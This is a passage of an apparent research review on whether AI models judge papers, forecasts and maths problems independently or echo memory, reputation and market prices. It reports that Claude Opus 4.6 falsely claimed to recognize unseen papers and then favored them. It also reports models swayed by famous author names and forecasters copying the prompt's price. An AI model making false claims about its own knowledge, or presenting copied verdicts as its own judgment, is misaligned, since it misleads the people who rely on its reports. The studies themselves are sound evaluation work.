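The results for the 2024 arXiv papers are less reassuring. GPT-5.5 claimed to remember 44 percent of them from the title, and 82 percent of those claims were right. It might really remember them, since people had more time to write about these papers. Or it may just answer "accept" for any paper it has heard of, which would often be right because accepted papers get more attention. The corrected score covers only the ICLR papers, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

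On the sixth cue, neither model's continuations had much in common with the real abstracts. The average score was at most 0.005 on ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Two unrelated abstracts would normally score well above that because they share words like "the" and "of", so the models presumably didn't attempt the task. As with the completion tests described earlier, this failure is weak evidence that the models hadn't memorized the text.

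A better test is whether GPT-5.5 predicted decisions more accurately for the papers it claimed to remember, and it did not. On the ICLR papers, it correctly predicted the decisions for about 58 percent of the 121 papers it had claimed to remember under at least one cue, and 65 percent of the 78 it had not. On the arXiv papers, it was correct for 67 percent and 66 percent, respectively. The samples are small, so a modest benefit is still possible. A rough 95 percent interval for the ICLR difference runs from 21 points worse to 7 points better, and the arXiv result is consistent with an improvement of up to about 15 points.

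GPT-5.5 was more accurate on the papers whose decision it had "recalled" correctly, but Konan and colleagues point out that this comparison is circular, so it doesn't show that memory helped. A model that remembers nothing could form an impression from the title and abstract and report it as a memory. If its full reviews agreed with those impressions 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), they would be right for 80 percent of the papers the model "recalled" correctly and 20 percent of those it "recalled" wrongly. A fair comparison has to sort papers by whether the model claims to remember them, regardless of whether the claim is correct.

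The team's own models could not have memorized the ICLR test decisions, because they were built on Qwen2.5, an older model that predates all of those decisions. The team trained it on the decisions for thousands of other papers, and the best version correctly predicted 68 percent of the ICLR test decisions from images of the pages. Its predictions therefore relied on the committees' general standard, learned from other papers, rather than on their verdict on the particular paper.

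What it learned may be rather shallow, though. Squeezing all the pages into one image left only about 30 percent of the text readable but lowered accuracy by just 2.2 points. A simple formula based on features such as length and references to figures reached 61 percent, not far below GPT-5.5. Even length may partly reflect the review process, because the team used versions of the papers that authors could revise after seeing their reviews.

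### Claiming to recognize a paper

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions that had no decisions yet. The models reviewed them between 8 and 15 November 2026, without web access, and the conference is due to announce its decisions on 16 December. Guo also included papers from ICLR 2026, whose decisions were already public.

In one test, the models saw only a paper's title and had to say whether they knew the paper and who its first author was. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of 60 papers whose outcomes were already decided and gave a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. It recognized none of 20 invented titles. It recognized prominent papers more often, including 10 of the 15 chosen for talks but only 4 of the 15 that their authors had withdrawn. The older Claude Opus 4.6 recognized one of the 60, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra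 recognized none. Asking for the author helps test recall because a model can't easily guess a name.

Opus 4.6 made many more claims of recognition when it was reviewing, saying that it recognized the paper in 19 of its 284 reviews of ICLR 2027 submissions. All 19 papers had first appeared on arXiv three to nine months after the model's release, so it can hardly have known them. It favored 15 of the 19. This alone isn't very surprising, because Opus 4.6 favored 62 percent of a random sample of submissions. At that rate, we would expect it to favor about 12 of the 19, and it would favor 15 or more by chance about one time in ten.

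The decided papers give stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 reported recognizing 11 of the 39 and accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. Guo estimated that it would have accepted about 5 if it had judged them like other papers with the same outcomes. That estimate uses acceptance rates based on only four to eight papers per outcome, but after allowing for the small samples, Guo puts the probability of 11 acceptances at 6 in 10,000.

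Opus 5.5, which demonstrably knew many of these papers, did not show this pattern. It claimed to recognize the paper in 14 reviews of decided papers and accepted 5 of them, exactly as many as expected. The other model, whose claims of recognition were mostly or entirely false, was much more lenient toward the papers it claimed to recognize.

Opus 4.6's behavior has at least two possible explanations. It may have believed it knew a paper, assumed the paper was well known, and trusted it more. Or it may have liked the paper first and then mistaken its quality for familiarity. In separate sessions, Opus 4.6 was asked only whether it recognized the 39 papers, not to review them, and it recognized none. Something in the full text or in the task of reviewing therefore apparently prompted it to claim recognition. A tester could separate the two explanations with a label swap, telling the model that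 an obscure paper is widely known and checking whether it rates the paper higher.

A model's claim to recognize a paper doesn't measure its memory of that paper. Discarding every paper that Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize would have removed papers it had never seen and made its average verdict look harsher than it was.

A reviewer could also repeat the opinion that a paper's authors give of their own work. To test this, Guo made two versions of each of 21 papers, one without the authors' statements of limitations and negative results and one without the same amount of background text. Opus 5.5's rankings of the two versions differed by an average of only 1.4 percentile points, and the two GPT models' by 1.1. Opus 5.5 also favored the same four papers either way. The authors' admissions don't seem to have influenced these models' verdicts much.

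### Refereeing papers before publication

Finance and accounting journals keep their referee reports confidential, but anyone can see which papers they publish. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee 276 papers presented at finance meetings in 2024. The model's training text ended on 1 October 2023, three months before the first meeting, and none of the papers appeared in a journal before 28 October 2023. Within two years of the meetings, the three leading finance journals had published 18 of the papers.

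A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44 percent more likely to be among the 18, a rise of 2.9 percentage points from a base of 6.5 percent. GPT-4o also scored each paper on four qualities. Its scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Giving GPT-4o a well-known guide to refereeing, which stresses the importance of the question, didn't help.

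To test for memory, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a new session whether each paper had been published. It said it didn't know for 96 percent of the papers when given only the title, and for 90 percent when given the authors as well. With the authors included, it said that 10.4 percent of the unpublished papers had been published, compared with 7.4 percent of the published ones, so it was evidently guessing. Taking these claims into account hardly changed the relationship between its scores and publication.

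Yet GPT-4o had given scores 0.41 standard deviations higher to the papers it later called published. The result for Opus 4.6 was similar, but GPT-4o's reviews and claims came from separate sessions, so neither could have influenced the other. Unless the difference was chance, something about the papers must have affected both. It could have been the authors' names, which were in the files GPT-4o reviewed, since it is reasonable to guess that a prominent author's paper was published. In this sample, though, the authors' schools and publication records did not predict which papers the top journals accepted.

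The model can't remember a publication that came after its cutoff, but it could remember what people said about the paper before then. Finance papers often circulate as drafts for years, and an author's website might mention that a journal had asked for revisions. Lu's team did exclude one paper that had been submitted before the cutoff and whose journal GPT-4o could name.

The study concludes that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it matters. That may be true, but 18 publications is a small sample. When the team repeated the exercise with GPT-5, the coefficient was 0.677 for correctness and 0.389 for significance. Only the correctness coefficient was statistically significant, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ.

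### Famous names on economics papers

An earlier experiment, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), combined anonymous reviewing with a label swap. Its 1,220 papers consisted of ten recent articles from each of 100 economics journals, articles from unranked journals, and fake papers written by models. Four models, all now old, rated the papers from 1 to 6 as if for a leading journal, without seeing the authors' names or the journals the articles came from.

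All four models gave better ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. The team chose articles published in late 2024 and early 2025 so that the models would not remember them, but most economics papers circulate as drafts before publication, so the models may have seen some of the drafts.

A further test makes recognition less likely as the main explanation. The team varied how much of each paper Gemma 3 saw. Its ratings clearly varied with the journal's rank when it saw half or all of the paper, but hardly at all when it saw only 1 percent, about 120 words for an average paper. If Gemma had mainly been recognizing papers and recalling their standing, the opening lines should often have been enough to produce the same pattern.

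The researchers then took 330 of the papers and changed the author or the institution. These were the effects on the rating, in points, compared with the anonymous version:

| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
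| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Adding a leading male economist's name raised GPT-4o mini's ratings by more than the 0.30-point difference between a top-25 journal and one ranked 51 to 75. Invented names also raised its ratings by about 0.1 points, so part of the increase came from having any name. Famous economists' names had little effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings, but universities did affect them, so a model unaffected by swapping one kind of label may still be affected by swapping another.

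These results are consistent with the models judging the text to some extent and then adjusting for the name. They also mean that a model that rates anonymous papers sensibly can still be influenced by reputation once the names are restored.

### What does agreement with human reviewers show?

Human reviewers respond to authors' names too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a field experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent potential reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

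This matters for the usual practice of judging LLM judges by their agreement with people. Suppose the human score for a paper is

H = Q + R,

where Q is the paper's quality and R is its authors' reputation, and suppose the two are independent and vary equally. A model that measured quality perfectly and ignored reputation would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the human scores. A model that knew nothing about quality and only followed reputation would also reach 0.71. A model that copied the human mixture would reach 1. The most independent judge would therefore look worse than the one that shared the reviewers' bias, and no better than one that never read the paper.

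ICLR hides the authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce this problem. Guo compared the models with one human reviewer per ICLR paper, measuring how closely each one's ranking of the papers matched the average of the other two reviewers. Across more than 36,000 submissions, the correlation between one reviewer and the other two was only 0.20, which is a low standard for the models to meet. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5 reached 0.44, compared with 0.23 for the single human. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the human. All three models scored higher than the human reviewers, but the 95 percent intervals for the differences just include zero.

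The models can't have been remembering the decisions on the submissions, because none had been made yet. But Guo used only submissions that were also on arXiv, where the authors' names are public, so some human reviewers may have known whose paper they were reading. Models may also have written some of the reviews attributed to humans. Lu and colleagues note that an AI detector classified about 21 percent of the reviews at the previous year's ICLR as entirely machine-written. If the detector was roughly right and reviewers haven't changed their habits since, part of the agreement is between one model and another.

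Two models can also agree about which papers are better but disagree about how good they are. Opus 4.6 favored 62 percent of the random submissions, while Opus 5.5 favored 10 percent of the same ones. Yet their rankings of another 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. The papers and their reception were the same for both models, so the difference in how many they favored must come from the models.

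Models and people agree less about which papers are outstanding than about which to accept. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, of which 100 were accepted as talks, 100 were accepted as posters and 100 were rejected. The models' training ended before the submission period. All three rated the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones, but none rated the talks significantly higher than the posters. Human reviewers rated the talks significantly higher, with a median score of 6.5 compared with 5.33 for the posters.

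That comparison favors the humans, because the conference used their ratings when it chose the talks. A model could disagree with the selection and still be right about the papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez say that the decisions are imperfect proxies for quality. The models complained more often than the humans about missing comparisons with other methods and less often about computing costs, so the two groups may have given similar scores for different reasons.

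Prize-winning papers show a similar gap. GPT-6.1 Sol gave one of the two lower ratings on ICLR's four-point scale to 16 of 20 winners that the models did not recognize, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 18 of 20. Neither ranked the winners noticeably above ordinary submissions, but Gemini 4 Argon placed the typical winner at the 77th percentile and the typical submission at the 58th. The GPT models may be bad at recognizing importance, as the finance results would suggest, or prizes may also depend partly on luck and reputation.

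Gemini 4 Argon also did very well on Guo's decided papers. Its percentiles ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 92 percent of the time, although it had recognized only one of 60 papers in the title test. The set was small and included some easy cases, such as papers with very low human ratings. The model might also have remembered papers that the title test missed. The ICLR 2027 decisions will help settle this for the models that reviewed those papers in November. Guo has preregistered the analysis, with up to 1,000 randomly chosen submissions for the two GPT models but only 39 for Gemini 4 Argon.

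Even those decisions will measure agreement with a committee. Testers can check a model's judgment of correctness in ways that don't depend on anyone's reputation, such as by planting an error in a paper and seeing whether the model finds it. Guo cites an early study by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 found planted errors in 7 of 13 short papers. The same model misjudged 6 of 10 pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better. It is much harder to create a paper whose importance is known in advance. Researchers can wait to see how often others cite a paper, but citations depend partly on who wrote it.

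## Do models add anything to the crowd's forecast?

Forecasting avoids the main problem with judging papers, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a $1 contract trades at 36 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 36 percent. A model can estimate the same probability. Once the outcome is known, a tester can compare it with both estimates and check whether the model's estimate added any information to the crowd's.

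The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

### Copying the price

Every two weeks, ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives models 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't be in their training data. Half of the questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On the main leaderboard, the prompt for a platform question includes the platform's own forecast, usually from ten days before the model's answer is due.

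*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) noted that GPT-4.5 led on market questions, although the benchmark by then included several newer models. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point.

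This is sensible for a forecaster with nothing to add, since market prices are usually accurate. But it makes GPT-4.5 like the follower in Goldman's argument, and someone who already has the price learns nothing from its forecast. The institute's separate Baseline leaderboard is for models that get neither market prices nor outside tools. There, the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 on the leaderboard with prices. A weak model that copies a good price scores nearly as well as a strong one, so giving models the prices had hidden some of their progress.

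A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, but ForecastBench has better evidence for the models it runs itself, because it tests them on the same questions with and without the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) compared 46 such pairs, covering 17 base models. For all 17, adding the price to the prompt moved the forecasts closer to it, typically by about 8 percentage points, and improved the Brier score. A tester could go further by giving the model a false price, such as 60 percent instead of the real 36, and measuring how far its forecast moves toward the false one.

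### Are models as good as the best human forecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Earlier that month, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating AI systems.

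The institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, so Cassi's lead could easily be due to chance. That result doesn't show that they are equally accurate, however. The institute acknowledged that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It also had to compare people and systems that had answered different questions, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

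Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days later. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. It objects that the human forecasts were a snapshot from July 2024, made by people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and update their answers. It also objects that the institute's announcement didn't mention the copying the institute had found in GPT-4.5, or examine whether the top systems were doing the same.

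Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and it wrote in explaining one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The superforecasters, by contrast, put a rate cut in September 2025 at 100 percent when the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One such win proves little, because a market forecast of 92 percent would have a Brier score of 0.0064, hardly worse than the superforecasters' perfect 0.

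The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on another contest, in which ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

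The best systems therefore seem to be close to skilled people in accuracy, though they may achieve this partly by repeating good published forecasts.

### The copier line

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, proposed comparing every ForecastBench entry with one that just submits the price in its prompt. The benchmark's scoring rule makes this possible. For each market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If A is the average of these differences, the published score is

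Brier Index = (1 − √(A + C)) × 100,

where C is the average squared error of that due-date price over all resolved questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. On this index, higher is better. The superforecasters had A = −0.0173, which gives 75.6. The price in the prompt is ten days older than the due-date price, and its squared error is about 0.0076 larger. A pure copier therefore has A = 0.0076 and scores 70.93.

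ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 when they weren't given the market price, barely better than always answering 50 percent. When they were given the price, the median rose to 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster that just copied the price.

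Dominus also tested 527 entries individually, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests, since a few entries would beat the market by luck. The post says these forecasters lost to the price "they were handed", but the test used the due-date price, which no prompt included. An entry that perfectly copied the price in its prompt would start 0.0076 behind the due-date price and could easily be among the 442. The 204 entries at or below the copier's score are a fairer count.

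Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) were the two entries that beat the due-date price before the correction. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning. But the institute singled out Cassi because it ranked high on the same leaderboard, so its p-value probably makes it look better than it is.

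Dominus cautions that a forecast's similarity to a market price is not evidence of how the system produced it, especially for outside entries, whose prompts are not public. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Forecasts can score below the copier's overall and still be useful, because they may contain information that the market has missed.

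### Combining the model with the market

One way to look for such knowledge is to mix the two forecasts. Let q be the market price, m the model's forecast and o the outcome, and let the mixture be

w·m + (1 − w)·q.

If there is no limit on w, the weight that gives the lowest Brier score is

w = average of (o − q)(m − q) / average of (m − q)².

The market's error is o − q, and the model's departure from the price is m − q. Their product is positive when the model departs from the price in the direction of the outcome. A model that adds random noise to the price gets a weight of about zero, because its departures are unrelated to the market's errors. If a model copies the price exactly, m − q is always zero and no weight can be estimated. A reliably positive weight means that the model's departures tended to be in the direction of the outcome. If the price is unbiased, nobody can predict the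 direction of its error from the price alone, so the model must have had some information that the price lacked.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues ran this test at Bridgewater AIA Labs in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). In their system, several agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervisor then runs more searches to settle their disagreements. They asked about 322 actively traded markets on five dates each, for a total of 1,610 questions. The market did better than the system, with a Brier score of 0.111 compared with 0.126. Yet in the fitted mixture of the two forecasts, the system had a weight of 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The mixture scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting, better than either forecast alone.

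These figures also rule out simple copying. It follows from the formula that

model's score − market's score = (1 − 2w) × average of (m − q)².

With a weight of 0.33 and a difference of 0.015, the average of (m − q)² must be about 0.044. The system's forecasts therefore typically differed from the price by around 21 percentage points.

A biased market could also produce a positive weight. Suppose every price is 90 percent but only 80 percent of the events happen. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent would get a weight of (−0.1 × −0.4) / (−0.4)² = 0.25 without knowing anything about any event. Alur's team didn't correct the prices for bias before fitting the weight, so some of the 0.33 could have come from market bias.

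Leaked news is another possible explanation, because the markets had already closed and a search can return articles published after the forecast date. The team estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results contained such later information. Allowing for this hardly changed the system's accuracy, but they checked this on ForecastBench questions, not on the actively traded markets.

A live test in August 2025 avoided the leaks by having the system forecast markets that were still open, and withheld the price by denying it access to the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), but that is too few markets to establish a difference. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50 percent.

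Search also made a large difference on 76 market questions from ForecastBench:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model with the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model made the price forecast less accurate, as the baseline models did in Dominus's analysis. With search, it was more accurate than the price, without having seen it. On the same questions, Alur and colleagues report a weight of 0.87 for their system. This result is less clean than the 0.33 because the forecasts behind it seem to come from the run that already had the price.

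### Evidence that models add almost nothing

Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems, reached a much less favorable conclusion in its self-published study *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, using 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. The group used logistic regression to predict each outcome, first from the price alone and then from the price and the model's forecast together. It measured how much adding the forecast raised the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The first regression can already correct a market that is too confident, so the forecaster who always answers 50 percent would add nothing by this measure.

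Adding any second forecast improves the fit by chance, by about 1/(2N) on average for N questions. After subtracting this, the group found that the models added about 0.001, with no sign that newer models added more. Superforecasters added about 0.09 in the one round for which ForecastBench has released human forecasts. Since e^0.09 is about 1.09, their forecasts would typically raise the probability given to the true outcome by about 9 percent, for example from 0.70 to 0.77, while the models' forecasts would raise it by about 0.1 percent.

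The human figure may overstate the superforecasters' advantage over the market. On their questions, the study gives the market a Brier score of 0.131, while Dominus gives the due-date price 0.100 on almost the same questions. The study therefore seems to have used the older price from the prompt, and the superforecasters could have read up to ten days of news that this price didn't reflect. But their score of 0.083 also beat the due-date price, so fresher news probably doesn't explain their whole advantage.

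Search may explain much of the disagreement with Alur and colleagues. Most of the models in the Vaticinus study answered from memory or from a fixed selection of news, whereas the AIA Forecaster could keep searching and follow up on what it found. Outside systems with research tools added more in the Vaticinus study, at 0.004, but nearly all of that gain disappears when the best round is left out. It is plausible that models contribute mostly by finding news the market has missed, but this has not yet been well tested.

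A positive weight, even if correct, doesn't mean the whole forecast is the model's own judgment. A search for news about an election returns polls and turnout figures, but also columnists' predictions. A model that repeats a well-informed columnist's prediction could add information missing from the price without making its own judgment. To check for this, a tester could remove the predictions from the search results, leave the facts in, and measure how much of the weight remains.

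### The market price at the model's cutoff

Comparing the latest market price with the forecast of a model that can't search is unfair, because the traders may have had months of extra news. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore used the market price at each model's knowledge cutoff. He gave 15 models 208 questions from Manifold, a platform where people bet with play money. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

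The matching works badly for recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff of August 2025, and 156 of the 208 questions had resolved by then. For these questions, the price at the cutoff was usually the closing price, which often reflects an outcome that traders already know or are nearly sure of. The model might have learned the outcome in training, but its score of 0.273 suggests that it often did not learn it or could not reproduce it.

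GPT-5.4 gives a cleaner comparison because only 27 of the questions had resolved before its September 2024 cutoff. It scored 0.347, worse than the market's 0.204. Some of the matched prices were opening prices because nobody had traded on the question yet, and an opening price set after the cutoff could reflect later news. When Douven left out these questions, and others whose price hadn't moved, the market still beat every model.

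All 15 models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. They were evidently too confident, which makes it hard to tell how much information their forecasts contained. A model that gives 95 percent when it should give 60 gets a poor score, but its forecasts may still point in the right direction more often than not. Fitting a weight to combine the models' forecasts with the price at their cutoff, or at least correcting the overconfidence first, would show whether the forecasts contained any information that the price did not reflect. The instruction to think briefly and the 512-token limit on answers may also have hurt the scores.

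Models without search did better in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which gave them only the wording of questions from Polymarket. On 1,502 questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, better than the 0.216 it would have scored by giving every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes. The other three Claude models in the study had later cutoffs, so they might have seen some of the outcomes, yet they did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. A model can therefore have useful information about individual events without looking anything up. Li and colleagues didn't compare the forecasts with market prices, so the traders may already have had all of that information.

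### When the crowd is unsure

*TimeSeek* (2026) found that models did best relative to the market on questions where the price was close to 50 percent, and worst where it was close to 0 or 100. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench. This is partly because a price of 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a model needs only a little real knowledge to beat it. If the price is 97 percent and that confidence is justified, a model that disagrees can improve on the market's score only slightly and could do much worse.

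The models' errors in *TimeSeek* had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the market's. That rules out close copying but doesn't establish independent judgment, because random mistakes would also lower the correlation. The weight given to models in a combined forecast is more informative, because disagreeing with the market raises it only when the disagreement makes the forecast more accurate.

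Models that can search the web may find the odds and stay close to them. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents forecast all 104 matches, and their probabilities closely followed the bookmaker's. The best agent scored 0.471 and the bookmaker 0.469. These scores are presumably totals over a win, a draw and a loss, so they aren't comparable with the others here. Gemini, which rarely cited the odds, followed them least closely.

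The crowd's number can also make a model less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models predicted companies' earnings per share from their official filings, either directly or by adjusting the analysts' average forecast. Starting from the average raised the share of predictions within the analysts' range to 59.5 percent, from 41.1 percent, but it also increased the average error against the earnings the companies later reported. Scoring the models by their agreement with the analysts would have made the less accurate method look better.

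## Can a model reach a correct verdict that nobody has published?

Mathematics offers clearer evidence than forecasting, where a prediction can come true by luck and even a good one may rely heavily on a published price. If a model settles a question that experts had left open, and the answer goes against what most of them expected, it can't have copied the answer from them. In November 2026, OpenAI's models did this for the question of how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, one of the best-known questions in theoretical computer science.

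### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the standard way takes n³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two matrices, because the product has n² entries and each one combines n pairs of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven, reportedly while trying to prove that eight was the minimum (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks, and the same method can be applied to the blocks, then to the blocks inside them, and so on. Each halving then takes seven smaller multiplications instead of eight, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

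The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because every method has to produce n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2. Decades of work had only brought the best known method down to about 2.371. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to obtain.

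OpenAI's models proved in early October that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November that it is also at least 9/4, which settled the question. For matrices with a million rows, n² is a trillion and n^2.25 is about 32 trillion. The November proof shows that any method needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, which is about 16 trillion here. Earlier lower bounds, such as 2.5n², were only a few trillion, and a constant like 2.5 doesn't affect the exponent.

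The November proof works by contradiction. If someone had a method that beat 9/4, they could use it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, where each node looks at no more than three bits. Companion papers prove that such networks can't shrink below a certain size. Repeated shrinking would eventually break that limit, so the faster method can't exist.

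A model that reported expert opinion on ω would have answered 2. By November, though, 9/4 was in print, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had shown in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) that the October approach could not get below it. A reader of those papers might have guessed that 9/4 was the final answer, but the number had originally come from OpenAI's models, and nobody had published an argument that ruled out reaching 2 by a quite different method.

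OpenAI also wrote the theorem about the exponent in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or what experts expected, so a label swap could not affect it. This is useful because some of these proofs are very hard for people to read. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who called the October results "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Go Check Yourself (2026) reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* that it rebuilt the part of the Lean proof about lists of distinct words and passed it through two separate checking programs.

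Human mathematicians have also proved the October bound again in their own ways. Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm, whereas the models' argument showed only that suitable algorithms exist.

The models borrowed a lot from other people, including the standard for what counts as a proof, but not the verdict on ω. The October proof combines a theory that Strassen published in 1988 with ideas that *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* describes as new. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists such new tools across the October release.

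In another case, earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. OpenAI explains that mathematicians believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better, but the model constructed some that do. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot.

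One correct proof is enough to show that a model can reach a verdict nobody had published. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because we hear mostly about the successes. The October release contained 337 results, according to Weinberg, but a tester needs a fixed set of problems to measure a success rate.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 problems from specialists in theoretical physics. As far as the team knew, none of the answers was public. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The team graded only the final answers, mostly numbers that a model could not easily guess. Five AI agents each attempted the whole set once with web search and once without it:

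| Model behind the agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many contributors made their problem by changing part of a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied. This amounts to a counterfactual edit, and some models failed it as we would expect if they were copying. One problem asked for the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional spacetime, while the related paper had used five dimensions. Gemini and GLM found the paper's formulas and applied them without adapting them. On another problem, even Opus used the starting data from a paper it had looked up instead of the data in the question, a mistake it did not make without web search.

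The disputed answers are the most convincing evidence. The team initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. The only human verdict on those problems had been wrong, so a model that somehow knew and repeated it would have scored higher at first. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports broken evaluations after experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks.

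This method would miss an error that an expert and Astra shared. Shared errors are a real possibility because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the team also can't rule out leaks. But both concerns apply only to some of the problems, and neither explains the cases where Astra disagreed with the experts and was right.

The problems were also fairly routine. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result, so the answers were new but came mostly from known methods. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, yet the scores hardly changed without web search. The team concludes that the models have memorized much of that literature.

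### Training on answers that a program can check

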